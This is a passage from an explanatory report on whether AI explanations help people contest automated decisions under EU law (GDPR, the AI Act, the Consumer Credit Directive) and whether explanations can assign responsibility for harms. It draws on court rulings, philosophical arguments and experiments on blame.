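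The organisation that deploys the system can better find out whether its users can do what it asks of them. It can mix cases with known errors into their work and count how many they catch. If trained staff with enough time catch most of the errors, it is reasonable to hold a user accountable for approving an obvious one. If they miss most of them, the organisation knows that its human check does not work and should be held accountable if it keeps relying on that check.

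## Can an explanation help someone challenge an automated decision?

Users of an AI system can ignore advice they doubt, but a person refused a loan because of that advice can only object afterwards, which is hard to do without knowing how the lender reached its decision. European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but lawyers have long disagreed about how much organisations have to explain.

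### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person request human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every score without considering it, because Europe's data protection authorities expect human involvement to be more than "a token review".

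Article 22 does not mention explanations. The GDPR refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that this was only a limited right to be informed about a system. Other lawyers, whom Huang and Grote cite, thought that a right to explanation followed from the right to contest, since neither right is much use without the other.

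On a narrow reading, a lender need only tell applicants that its scores depend on income and payment record, and roughly how much each counts. On a broad reading, it would also have to tell each applicant what lowered their own score. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only the general weights. Courts also tended to hold that people were not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores. In the SCHUFA case, however, the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought a person should receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

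### What the Court of Justice decided

In December 2023, the Court ruled in OQ's case, known as SCHUFA, that Article 22 applies to credit agencies when lenders draw strongly on their scores. Such an agency can no longer avoid a question like hers by saying that the lender made the decision. But the ruling did not settle how much the agency has to explain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that issue in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by withholding meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it could not provide that information.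 A second court had to enforce the decision but did not know what to require of the agency, so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. The word "actually" seems to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not require organisations to use any particular method.

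An applicant needs a concise and intelligible explanation, so handing over the algorithm would not be enough. Most people could not use a page of formulas, though an expert might want one. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) summarises an argument by Busuioc, Curtin and Almada that only disclosing the model itself allows proper scrutiny, because whoever writes an explanation chooses what to include. An auditor therefore needs the model to check the explanation given to the applicant.

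The Court also changed who decides about trade secrets. A company that cites trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ, now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. This lets an independent body examine the formula, even though the customer may never see it. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. By contrast, Górski notes that American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, because the decision had a separate rationale.

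In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the new guidance and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information, according to Rijo.

### Three rights to an explanation

Two newer laws contain their own rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides one for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including employment, education and credit assessment. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides the other right.

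| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of most Annex III systems, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
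| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, including the procedure and principles actually applied | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| Who owes it | The organisation responsible for the processing, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
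| Position in December 2026 | Applies | Uncertain before December 2027 | Applies through national law, due from 20 November 2026 |

The word "solely" leaves a gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer gives the score some weight but really considers the whole application, the refusal probably falls outside Article 22. The two newer laws largely close this gap because they also cover decisions in which a person had the final say.

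The AI Act adds less for borrowers than it seems to, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that for credit scoring, the credit directive applies instead. Article 86 matters more to someone like a rejected job applicant, who has no equivalent of that directive. Even then, the employer gives the explanation, and it may know how it used the system but little about how the developer built it.

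### Which rights apply in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons: technical standards were late, national authorities had been slow to set up their supervision, and companies faced a heavier burden than expected.

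It is unclear whether people can already use Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and that Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendment did not change the Act's general start date, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed.

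A transitional rule adds to the difficulty. Under the amended text reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. But a private employer that installed its hiring software in 2025 could argue that it owes rejected applicants nothing under Article 86 until the software's design changes significantly. A court might disagree, but relying on the article is still risky.

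The rules on credit are more settled. The Consumer Credit Directive, as adopted in 2023, required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national legislation, so a borrower's exact rights depend on the country. The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU. The United Kingdom replaced its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in February 2026 and now generally permits significant automated decisions if organisations provide safeguards.

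A large fine against Uber shows that the GDPR is strong but can work slowly. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and had blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the app. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority, no human intervened in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions.

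Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The drivers succeeded because the association collected their complaints and an authority had the power to investigate, not because each driver had received a good explanation. The case still took six years, and a fine does not by itself repay a driver's lost income.

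### Justification, recourse and contestation

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people understand and challenge decisions. Huang and Grote argue that explanations can serve different purposes, and that the information someone needs depends on the purpose.

Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all. A lender has to show that its scores are reliable and fair for applicants in general, mostly by testing them on many cases. Ordinary applicants cannot do this testing, but they are entitled to know that competent people have done it.

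Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. A lender might tell an applicant that she would qualify with a slightly higher income. This presupposes that the refusal was correct and that it is up to her to change. It can also be poor advice, because a counterfactual like this describes a different situation but not how to get there, and usually treats each input as independent. For example, an applicant told to raise both her income and her savings might only need to raise her income, because higher earnings would let her save more.

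Contesting a decision means demanding that the organisation revoke it, or at least review, correct or rerun it. In Huang and Grote's account, the applicant needs enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review. She does not have to prove that the lender was wrong, but she has to find the evidence herself. The lender may prefer that she doesn't, because an error could reduce trust in it or make it liable.

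A single counterfactual will rarely serve both recourse and contestation. For recourse, it has to involve something the person can change, such as an open loan. Showing discrimination requires a factor that should not have affected the decision, often one the person cannot change, such as age or race. The counterfactual the Court suggested could therefore help an applicant who wants to try again but be useless to one who thinks the lender treated her unfairly.

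### An error that the explanation exposes

The applicant in the earlier credit example scored 500 and needed more than 580. Suppose one of the missed payments on her file was for a phone contract belonging to someone else with the same name. The lender tells her that without this missed payment she would have scored 610 and got the loan.

The explanation is useful to her because it points to an entry that the lender cannot check but that she knows is wrong, since she never had the contract. She disputes the entry, the agency deletes it, and the lender runs the model again and approves the loan. Neither she nor the lender needs to understand the rest of the model.

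The explanation also worked by luck, because the lender could instead have told her how much more income she needed. That would have been equally true, but she would have learned nothing about the phone contract. Huang and Grote give the similar example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it happens to mention that ratio. They recommend that the bank show Aisha the data it holds and ask whether the data are correct. This is cheaper than any XAI method and would catch more errors of this kind, although people can overlook mistakes in their own files.

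Sometimes the data are correct but the model's general pattern does not fit the person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the inference is usually reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95 percent of people, he has good grounds to think that he is among the other 5 percent. To make that argument, however, he has to know how diet, iron and his illness are connected, and the explanation includes only his diet.

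Discrimination is harder to find. In an example from Huang and Grote, a job applicant named Kenji hears that he would have been hired with one more year of experience. It might also be true that he would have been hired if he were white, which would give him much stronger grounds for a challenge. But software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision may report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to use the counterfactual about race whether or not it is the smallest change.

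Checking for discrimination properly takes many counterfactuals. A model that favours white men in particular might reject a woman who is not white even if only her race or only her sex were changed, so both must also be changed together. Testing every combination of *n* characteristics, each changed to one alternative, takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 counterfactuals, which is 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. If the model uses postcodes that are closely related to race instead of race itself, changing the applicant's race on the form will not reveal the discrimination.

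The law can make this search easier by limiting which data an organisation may use. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate financial information. Górski mentions research on credit scores that also draw on people's social networks. If an explanation showed that a lender had given a borrower a lower score because of their friends, the borrower would have a legal objection without needing to prove discrimination.

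### An error that the same explanation hides

Now suppose the phone contract did belong to the applicant, and she paid the bill two weeks late. The lender gives her the same explanation as before, that without this missed payment she would have scored 610 and got the loan.

This time the problem is what the model was built to predict. The lender wants to know who will repay a loan, but collecting that data takes years, so the developer trained the model to predict whether customers would pay any bill late in the next twelve months. People with irregular pay may often pay small bills late and still repay every loan. The model predicts late bills accurately, so it gives these people low scores.

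The explanation is faithful, easy to understand and specific about which data the lender used. The applicant will probably conclude from it that she is a bad risk. She could ask for more counterfactuals, but they would all describe how the model predicts late bills, so none would show her that it should have been predicting something else. A feature attribution might likewise correctly assign 80 of her lost points to her payment record without showing whether people who pay phone bills late are less likely to repay loans.

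To find the fault, somebody has to compare many customers' scores with what happened to their loans. The comparison would still be incomplete, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Such problems, which Huang and Grote treat as a matter of justification, are not rare. For instance, developers have used patients' costs to measure how much care they need, although a very ill patient who has trouble getting treatment may cost little.

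Whether the law would help her depends on how courts interpret it. The "principles actually applied" could include what the score predicts and why the lender thinks that is relevant. Similarly, under European guidelines that Górski quotes, organisations should explain why they consider each category of data pertinent. An applicant who received that information could at least ask what late phone bills have to do with loans. She could not raise that question from the counterfactual alone, even though it is the only example the Court gave.

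### Ranking XAI methods against the law

A company that wants to comply with the AI Act still has to choose a method for explaining its system's decisions. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rank ten such methods. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, robust and short. An explanation should include the inputs that mattered and leave out those that did not. It should also stay much the same when the case changes slightly, and resist manipulation to some extent.

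They rated each method from 1 to 5 on these properties by revising initial estimates from ChatGPT, then converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, got 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, and its average of 0.80 put it first. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the same output, came second with 0.68. By the same formula, a counterfactual method called DiCE gets 0.67 and LIME gets 0.40. DiCE loses points mainly because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs.

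The ranking stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights. For example, SHAP receives the highest rating for including only inputs that contribute, although some versions of it can attribute part of a prediction to an input that the model never uses.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. The scores can help an engineer rule out an unreliable method, but they measure how well an explanation describes the model, and someone contesting a decision may need to know what is wrong with the model. In the case of the late phone bill, even a perfect faithfulness score would not have helped.

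### Who chooses the explanation?

The organisation that made the decision usually also writes the explanation. In 2022 Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests, because the organisation can choose whichever defensible explanation suits it and nobody could easily accuse it of lying.

Huang and Grote call the same danger "explanation hacking", a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. A lender that suspects one of its entries is wrong could cite a different missed payment or the applicant's income instead. Kenji's employer could tell him about the year of experience. The selection doesn't have to be deliberate. Somebody at the company chose how the software measures the "smallest" change, and may not have thought about who might want to contest the result.

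Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that organisations should have to give the explanation that best conveys why they made the decision. That would prevent the crudest evasions, but Huang and Grote don't think it is enough to let people contest decisions. Even if Kenji's lack of experience was the main reason, he should be able to object if a white applicant with the same experience would have got the job.

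Companies have some reasons to be honest. A bank that misleads customers risks its reputation and, under the Court's ruling, may have to show a court what it actually did. But these risks are small if few customers complain, and customers who are given a plausible explanation have little reason to complain.

### Letting people test their own counterfactuals

Huang and Grote propose that the organisation let the affected person change details of their own case a limited number of times and see how the model responds. Kenji could enter a different race, and the loan applicant could remove each missed payment in turn. The organisation would lose some of its power to choose which explanation to give. People could also draw on what they know about themselves, such as which contract was never theirs.

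The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or learn private facts about people in its training data. Applicants therefore have to choose their questions carefully, either testing their most likely suspicions first or trying very different kinds of change. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a short document listing the inputs the model generally relies on most, and the kind of caseworker Vredenburgh proposed to help them decide what to ask.

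This would help anyone facing a wrong entry or direct discrimination. It would help less with the late phone bill, because every answer would come from the same badly designed model. But if the form let the applicant change the bill from "paid two weeks late" to "never paid" and her score stayed at 500, she would have reason to ask why the lender treats the two alike, and she would need a person to answer.

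She would also have to trust that the lender was running the same model that had refused her. A regulator could check this by resubmitting a sample of old applications and comparing the results with the original scores. Huang and Grote mainly conclude that counterfactuals require more resources and more outside support than they first appear to. They do not claim that their proposal is the only workable one.

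### Giving reasons for the decision

Górski argues that technical explanations are largely a "regulatory fiction" that lets companies comply with the law on paper while customers learn nothing useful. In earlier research he cites, lawyers were shown text with the most influential words highlighted and were unsure what to make of it. He would instead require "justifiable AI", in which a lender would have to set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from these to the refusal. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the defence of a whole model, but Górski means the reasons for one decision.

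Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give legal reasons that they can dispute, not to describe their mood or which neurons fired while they were thinking about the case. A judge who relies on an expert witness also cannot simply report that the expert has decided, and he thinks a bank should not be able to defer to a credit agency's score in the same way.

This deals with the late phone bill better than any XAI method, because the lender would have to say why the bill matters. But Górski accepts that the reasons given for a decision can differ from the process that produced it, and suggests that a language model could write those reasons, with a set of logical rules to keep it accurate. A lender could then send every refused applicant a persuasive letter that had nothing to do with the score. If the model had lowered someone's score because of their nationality,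 the letter might mention only income.

The comparison with judges suggests a partial solution. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons are bad, whatever the judge was privately thinking. A lender's reasons would be more useful if the lender likewise had to reconsider a refusal whenever those reasons turned out to be false or irrelevant. This would not expose a hidden reason such as nationality, and someone independent would still have to test the model for that. But the applicant with the late phone bill would no longer need to discover how the developer had trained the model. She could ask the lender to show that people who pay a phone bill two weeks late are less likely to repay a loan, and the lender would have to reconsider her application if it could not.

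## Can an explanation show who is responsible for a harm?

The applicant with a stranger's phone debt on her file could get the entry deleted and the loan approved. But suppose the correction took two months, and by then someone else had bought the flat she wanted. She would have good reason to ask who was responsible for the mistake. The phone company supplied the data, another firm calculated the score, and the lender refused her.

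An explanation might help show who is responsible in two ways. If a loan officer gets it before the decision, the officer may be able to notice an error, which makes it fairer to hold the officer responsible for missing it. If a court gets it after the harm, it may help the court find out what went wrong, but it cannot change what anybody knew beforehand.

### When the law demands an explanation

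Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, studied when American law and custom oblige people to explain their decisions. They found three usual conditions:

- The decision affected someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses her own savings owes nobody an explanation, but one who loses a client's money may.
- It is useful to know whether the decision was wrong, usually because somebody could then get compensation.
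- There is some reason to suspect a mistake. Perhaps a lender never looked at the applicant's credit report, or treated two apparently identical people differently.

These conditions can be met to different degrees, so a serious injury can justify demanding an explanation even when the evidence of a mistake is weaker. The applicant who lost the flat meets all three conditions.

In many civil cases, the person complaining presents evidence of a mistake, and the other side must then offer an innocent explanation or concede the point. A company could avoid doing either if it were allowed to answer that the computer decided and nobody knows why. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore recommend that AI systems provide explanations wherever the law would require one from a person. They think such an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were,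 whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases got different results. Engineers can often answer these questions by altering the inputs and running the system again, without revealing its code.

This is a good argument for explanations in court, especially because statistical evidence, the usual alternative, cannot show whether a lender wronged a particular applicant.

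However, the explanations that Doshi-Velez and colleagues have in mind cover only the system's output. They consider it a sufficient explanation in law to show that changing an applicant's race changes the result, and they leave it to the company to find out whether the data or the algorithm was at fault. That is reasonable if one company is responsible for both, but if one company supplied the data and another wrote the algorithm, a court has to know which was at fault before it can decide who is responsible.

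The law can also assign responsibility without any explanation, as it does under strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products.

### Keeping a person in control

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the many official demands for explainable AI are meant to achieve meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. On this view, someone who knows why a system produced an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it, so it makes sense to hold that person responsible for what happens.

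On this view, the explanation is for the user rather than the person affected by the decision. An applicant who hears that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her cannot tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. The officer needs to know the considerations behind the output, even if the system has a good track record. Similarly, even the best surgeon's record would not show that she was right to leave a sponge inside a patient.

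Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, argues that meaningful human control requires XAI because XAI lets people justify what they do. This claim is too strong as a general rule. As Robbins points out, someone in a self-driving car may not understand the situation in time to act, so control over the car may have to take another form.

Robbins opposes a general requirement that AI be explainable. He argues that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require an explanation.

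People can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, so this catch is less serious than it looks. The doctor with the sepsis warning saw that a drug might explain her patient's fast heart rate, though she could not have written a program to detect sepsis. Robbins's argument is stronger for simple decisions based on a few known factors, where an interpretable model is often enough.

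### An argument from reasons to responsibility

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a more detailed argument that the person overseeing a system needs its reasons. In their example, a personnel manager named Herbert uses a hiring system that recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because of her race and sex. An outside body has certified the system, and Herbert reasonably believes that it is unbiased. The argument goes as follows:

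1. When a high-stakes decision made with AI wrongs someone, there should be a person who is morally responsible for it.
2. The people who built or bought the system often cannot be that person.
3. A human being should therefore often make the final decision, with the system only giving recommendations.
4. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including what makes it wrong.
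5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, the person making the final decision is often not in that position.
6. A suitable explanation can put them in it.

The person overseeing the system therefore often needs an explanation to be responsible for the decision. Baum and colleagues leave open whether there are other ways to make sure someone is responsible, and they accept exceptions, such as decisions with very low stakes or extreme time pressure.

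They defend the first premise partly by arguing that Herbert will probably take more care if people can blame him. They also appeal to justice by comparing April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems wrong to leave April with nobody to blame too. This is persuasive, though April might be satisfied if the company apologised and paid her compensation, even if no individual deserved blame.

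The second premise is more doubtful. Baum and colleagues argue that developers may be unable to foresee a particular bad output, since even a well-tested system can fail when unusual features combine. Developers often cannot test for bias because they lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. The system might even be the least biased one anyone could build. But a developer who could not have foreseen April's rejection might still have foreseen that a system trained on past hiring decisions would discriminate against somebody. Philosophers disagree about whether such general foresight is enough for blame.

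The fourth and fifth premises are the core of the argument. Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues add a version in which he has doubts. He ranks April among the top three candidates for her experience, good grades and foreign language skills, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice would be arbitrary.

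This creates a dilemma for anyone who puts a person in charge of an unexplained system. If the person agrees with the recommendation, the system has added nothing to the decision. If they disagree and their own reasons are not conclusive, they have no good way to decide whether they or the system is right. The dilemma is a little overstated, because agreement from a reliable system can justify more confidence in the decision. A system's track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, but often the person's record is equally good or nobody has measured the two.

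Baum and colleagues argue that explanations stating the system's reasons would help Herbert most, because he could weigh them against his own. They define a reason as information that actually influenced the recommendation, even if it was false or irrelevant. The explanation can be short, since people usually mention only one or two of their reasons when they explain themselves.

The sixth premise depends on what Herbert can do with the explanation. If it mentions April's race, the problem is obvious. It is more likely to mention her college, hobbies and postcode, and then Herbert would have to realise that the college is historically Black or that most of her neighbours are Black. He could then check how the system rates similar candidates. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations will not always be enough, and in the experiments on reliance, explanations often failed to help people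 reject wrong advice. An unfaithful explanation that mentioned only a lack of experience could make matters worse, because it would give Herbert a better excuse than having no explanation.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that giving Herbert an explanation can make him responsible, not that an explanation reveals who was responsible. Baum and colleagues see it as an advantage that the person making the final decision is easy to identify. They mention the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where the most obvious candidate for blame was the operator who was supposed to intervene. But the person who is easiest to identify may not be the one most at fault, as with the loan officer who had three minutes for each application. Baum and colleagues accept that companies can share responsibility if they could and should have done more.

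### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

The worry behind the second premise goes back to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control, and that machines that learn from experience will do things their makers and operators can neither predict nor control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

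In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze applies this reasoning to loans that a computer grants or refuses by itself. An explanation might supply some of the missing knowledge about such a system but not the missing control.

Responsibility was hard to assign long before machine learning. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be difficult to blame any of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Sometimes the person at fault is just hard to identify, but in other cases perhaps nobody was at fault. For example, a phone company might mistype a few names a year, a scoring firm might match files by name, and a lender might refuse everyone below a fixed score. Each practice could be harmless alone, but together they could stop someone from getting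 a loan. Companies can also use the confusion to avoid blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps and that learning machines are only one of their causes. The first three columns of the table summarise their account, and the last is this report's assessment of how far explanations could help.

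| Gap | What is missing | Example | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A car crash that nobody individually could have predicted or prevented | Help a person who gets it in time to prevent the harm |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to give each other reasons for what they do | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Supply some of those reasons |
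| Public accountability | An account that public bodies give to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's AI system for its decisions | Help if the obstacle is a black-box model |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | A manager who considers only the technical benefits of AI | Make some problems easier to notice |

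Explanations could help most with moral accountability. A doctor who knows what influenced a diagnosis can discuss it with the patient if she has the time and is willing.

Explanations could narrow the culpability gap only if they arrive early enough for someone to foresee the harm. If nobody could have foreseen a crash, even a perfect explanation from investigators afterwards does not change that.

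The obstacle to public accountability is often organisational. Officials who once dealt with citizens directly have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, who rarely come into public view and may work for private companies. Agencies also pass data to each other, so a citizen may not know whom to ask about an error. Explaining the model would not solve these problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that promoters of explainable AI tend to overlook such social and political causes and risk treating responsibility as a purely technical problem.

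Explanations would probably contribute least to active responsibility. An engineer who learns that a model discriminates may still think that preventing discrimination is somebody else's job.

### Are AI systems just tools?

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a new gap in responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, summarise Joanna Bryson and Deborah Johnson's view that AI systems are human tools, however complicated they become. On this view, a system's behaviour reflects the decisions of the people who designed and used it, so those people remain responsible. Johnson adds that a gap can arise only if people choose to build systems they cannot understand or control.

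*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends a similar conclusion by considering when anger and blame are fitting. It is a mistake to be angry with a car for breaking down, and the paper argues that we should be just as detached towards AI systems, even those that resemble agents. If so, AI systems do not undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

These replies are a good answer to a lender that blames its software, but they don't show which person is responsible. A tool can have several makers, and they are not automatically to blame for everything people do with it, especially misuse they could not have foreseen.

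Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may cause some harms for which nobody is to blame, but they think society can tolerate this. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept similar failures of AI if its makers had reduced the risk, both overall and to each person, as far as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but they object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, while people still dispute what counts as reasonable care with AI.

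In the Blog of the APA, Goetze suggests that people can take responsibility for a harm without being to blame for it. Parents do this when they apologise for a child's behaviour and repair the damage. Likewise, the developers of a loan system and the lender's staff should explain its decisions, apologise for its errors and fix them. If they cannot explain the system, Goetze thinks they should replace it. This would give the applicant someone to talk to, but each of the three companies involved may expect another to come forward.

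### How explanations could misdirect blame

Lima and colleagues accept that AI systems need explanations but argue that post-hoc ones could shift blame away from developers.

First, people may blame the system. Lima and colleagues rely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to a person's reasons for acting. A system that seems to give its reasons might therefore look like a suitable target. It might also seem to have acted intentionally or to have been able to prevent the harm, and people blame each other more in either case. Lima and colleagues cite several experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, but those experiments did not establish that explanations increase the blame.

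Some research on explaining AI describes software in terms that could encourage this mistake. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of how intentional an AI agent's behaviour was, to help determine responsibility after the agent causes unintended harm. Investigators might find such a measure useful, but a high score would not make the software guilty. They would still have to ask who gave the agent its goals and who let it act on them.

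One definition of meaningful human control requires somebody to understand what a system can do and how it affects the world. A counterfactual explanation can make it look as if the affected person has that understanding. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with more collateral (property the lender could take if she did not repay). It may then seem that she could have avoided the refusal, although she has no property to offer and no say in the rules.

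Third, developers can take advantage of both mistakes, because they choose what the explanation contains and can emphasise the algorithm's role or the applicant's. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by letting an algorithm take it. Developers might also present explanations as proof of good conduct to avoid regulation. Users can shift blame onto affected people but may also absorb blame that belongs to developers.

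Lima and colleagues argue that it matters whom the public blames, even though courts can hold a company liable regardless. They say that public opinion influences legislation, and that people may resist laws that conflict with their sense of who is at fault. They recommend interpretable models where possible, explanations that do not present the algorithm as an agent, and laws that state each party's duties in advance.

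### Experiments on blame

A year later, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) used three online experiments with 1,153 people in the United States to test whether explanations affect whom people blame.

In the first study, 209 people read that a technology firm had used an AI system to hire software developers and that the system had rejected an applicant named Taylor. One group read no explanation for the rejection, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm deserved, from 0 to 6.

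The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, were set in an imaginary hospital. An AI system gave Taylor a low priority in the emergency room, and she either received medication after a long wait or died. In the first two experiments, the system openly cited sex as a reason, which no real employer or hospital would do. The third experiment therefore added explanations based on race, which doctors have sometimes used as a factor in decisions about kidney disease.

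Combining the three experiments gives the following results:

| Difference in the story | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation that was not discriminatory | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| A discriminatory explanation | Almost no effect | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| Death instead of treatment | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

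The content of the system's explanation affected whom people blamed, but whether the system gave one made no clear difference. In the hiring experiment, the discriminatory explanation increased blame for both the developer and the firm. Differences between the three versions accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in blame for the developer and 8 percent for the firm.

How much participants blamed the AI system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who emphasised the machine's role gave it about 1.8 points more blame, after allowing for their other reasons, and those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. Those who emphasised the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more, by about 0.3 points.

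These results are evidence against the first part of the 2022 argument, since systems that gave reasons attracted no more blame than systems that gave none. They also don't support the hope that explanations direct blame towards people, except when the explanation itself reveals something wrong. Lima and colleagues draw the same conclusion and mention an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

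The experiments did not test the second part, because nobody asked participants how much they blamed Taylor. The experiments also did not include explanations that told her what she could have done differently, which are the kind most likely to make a refusal look like her own fault.

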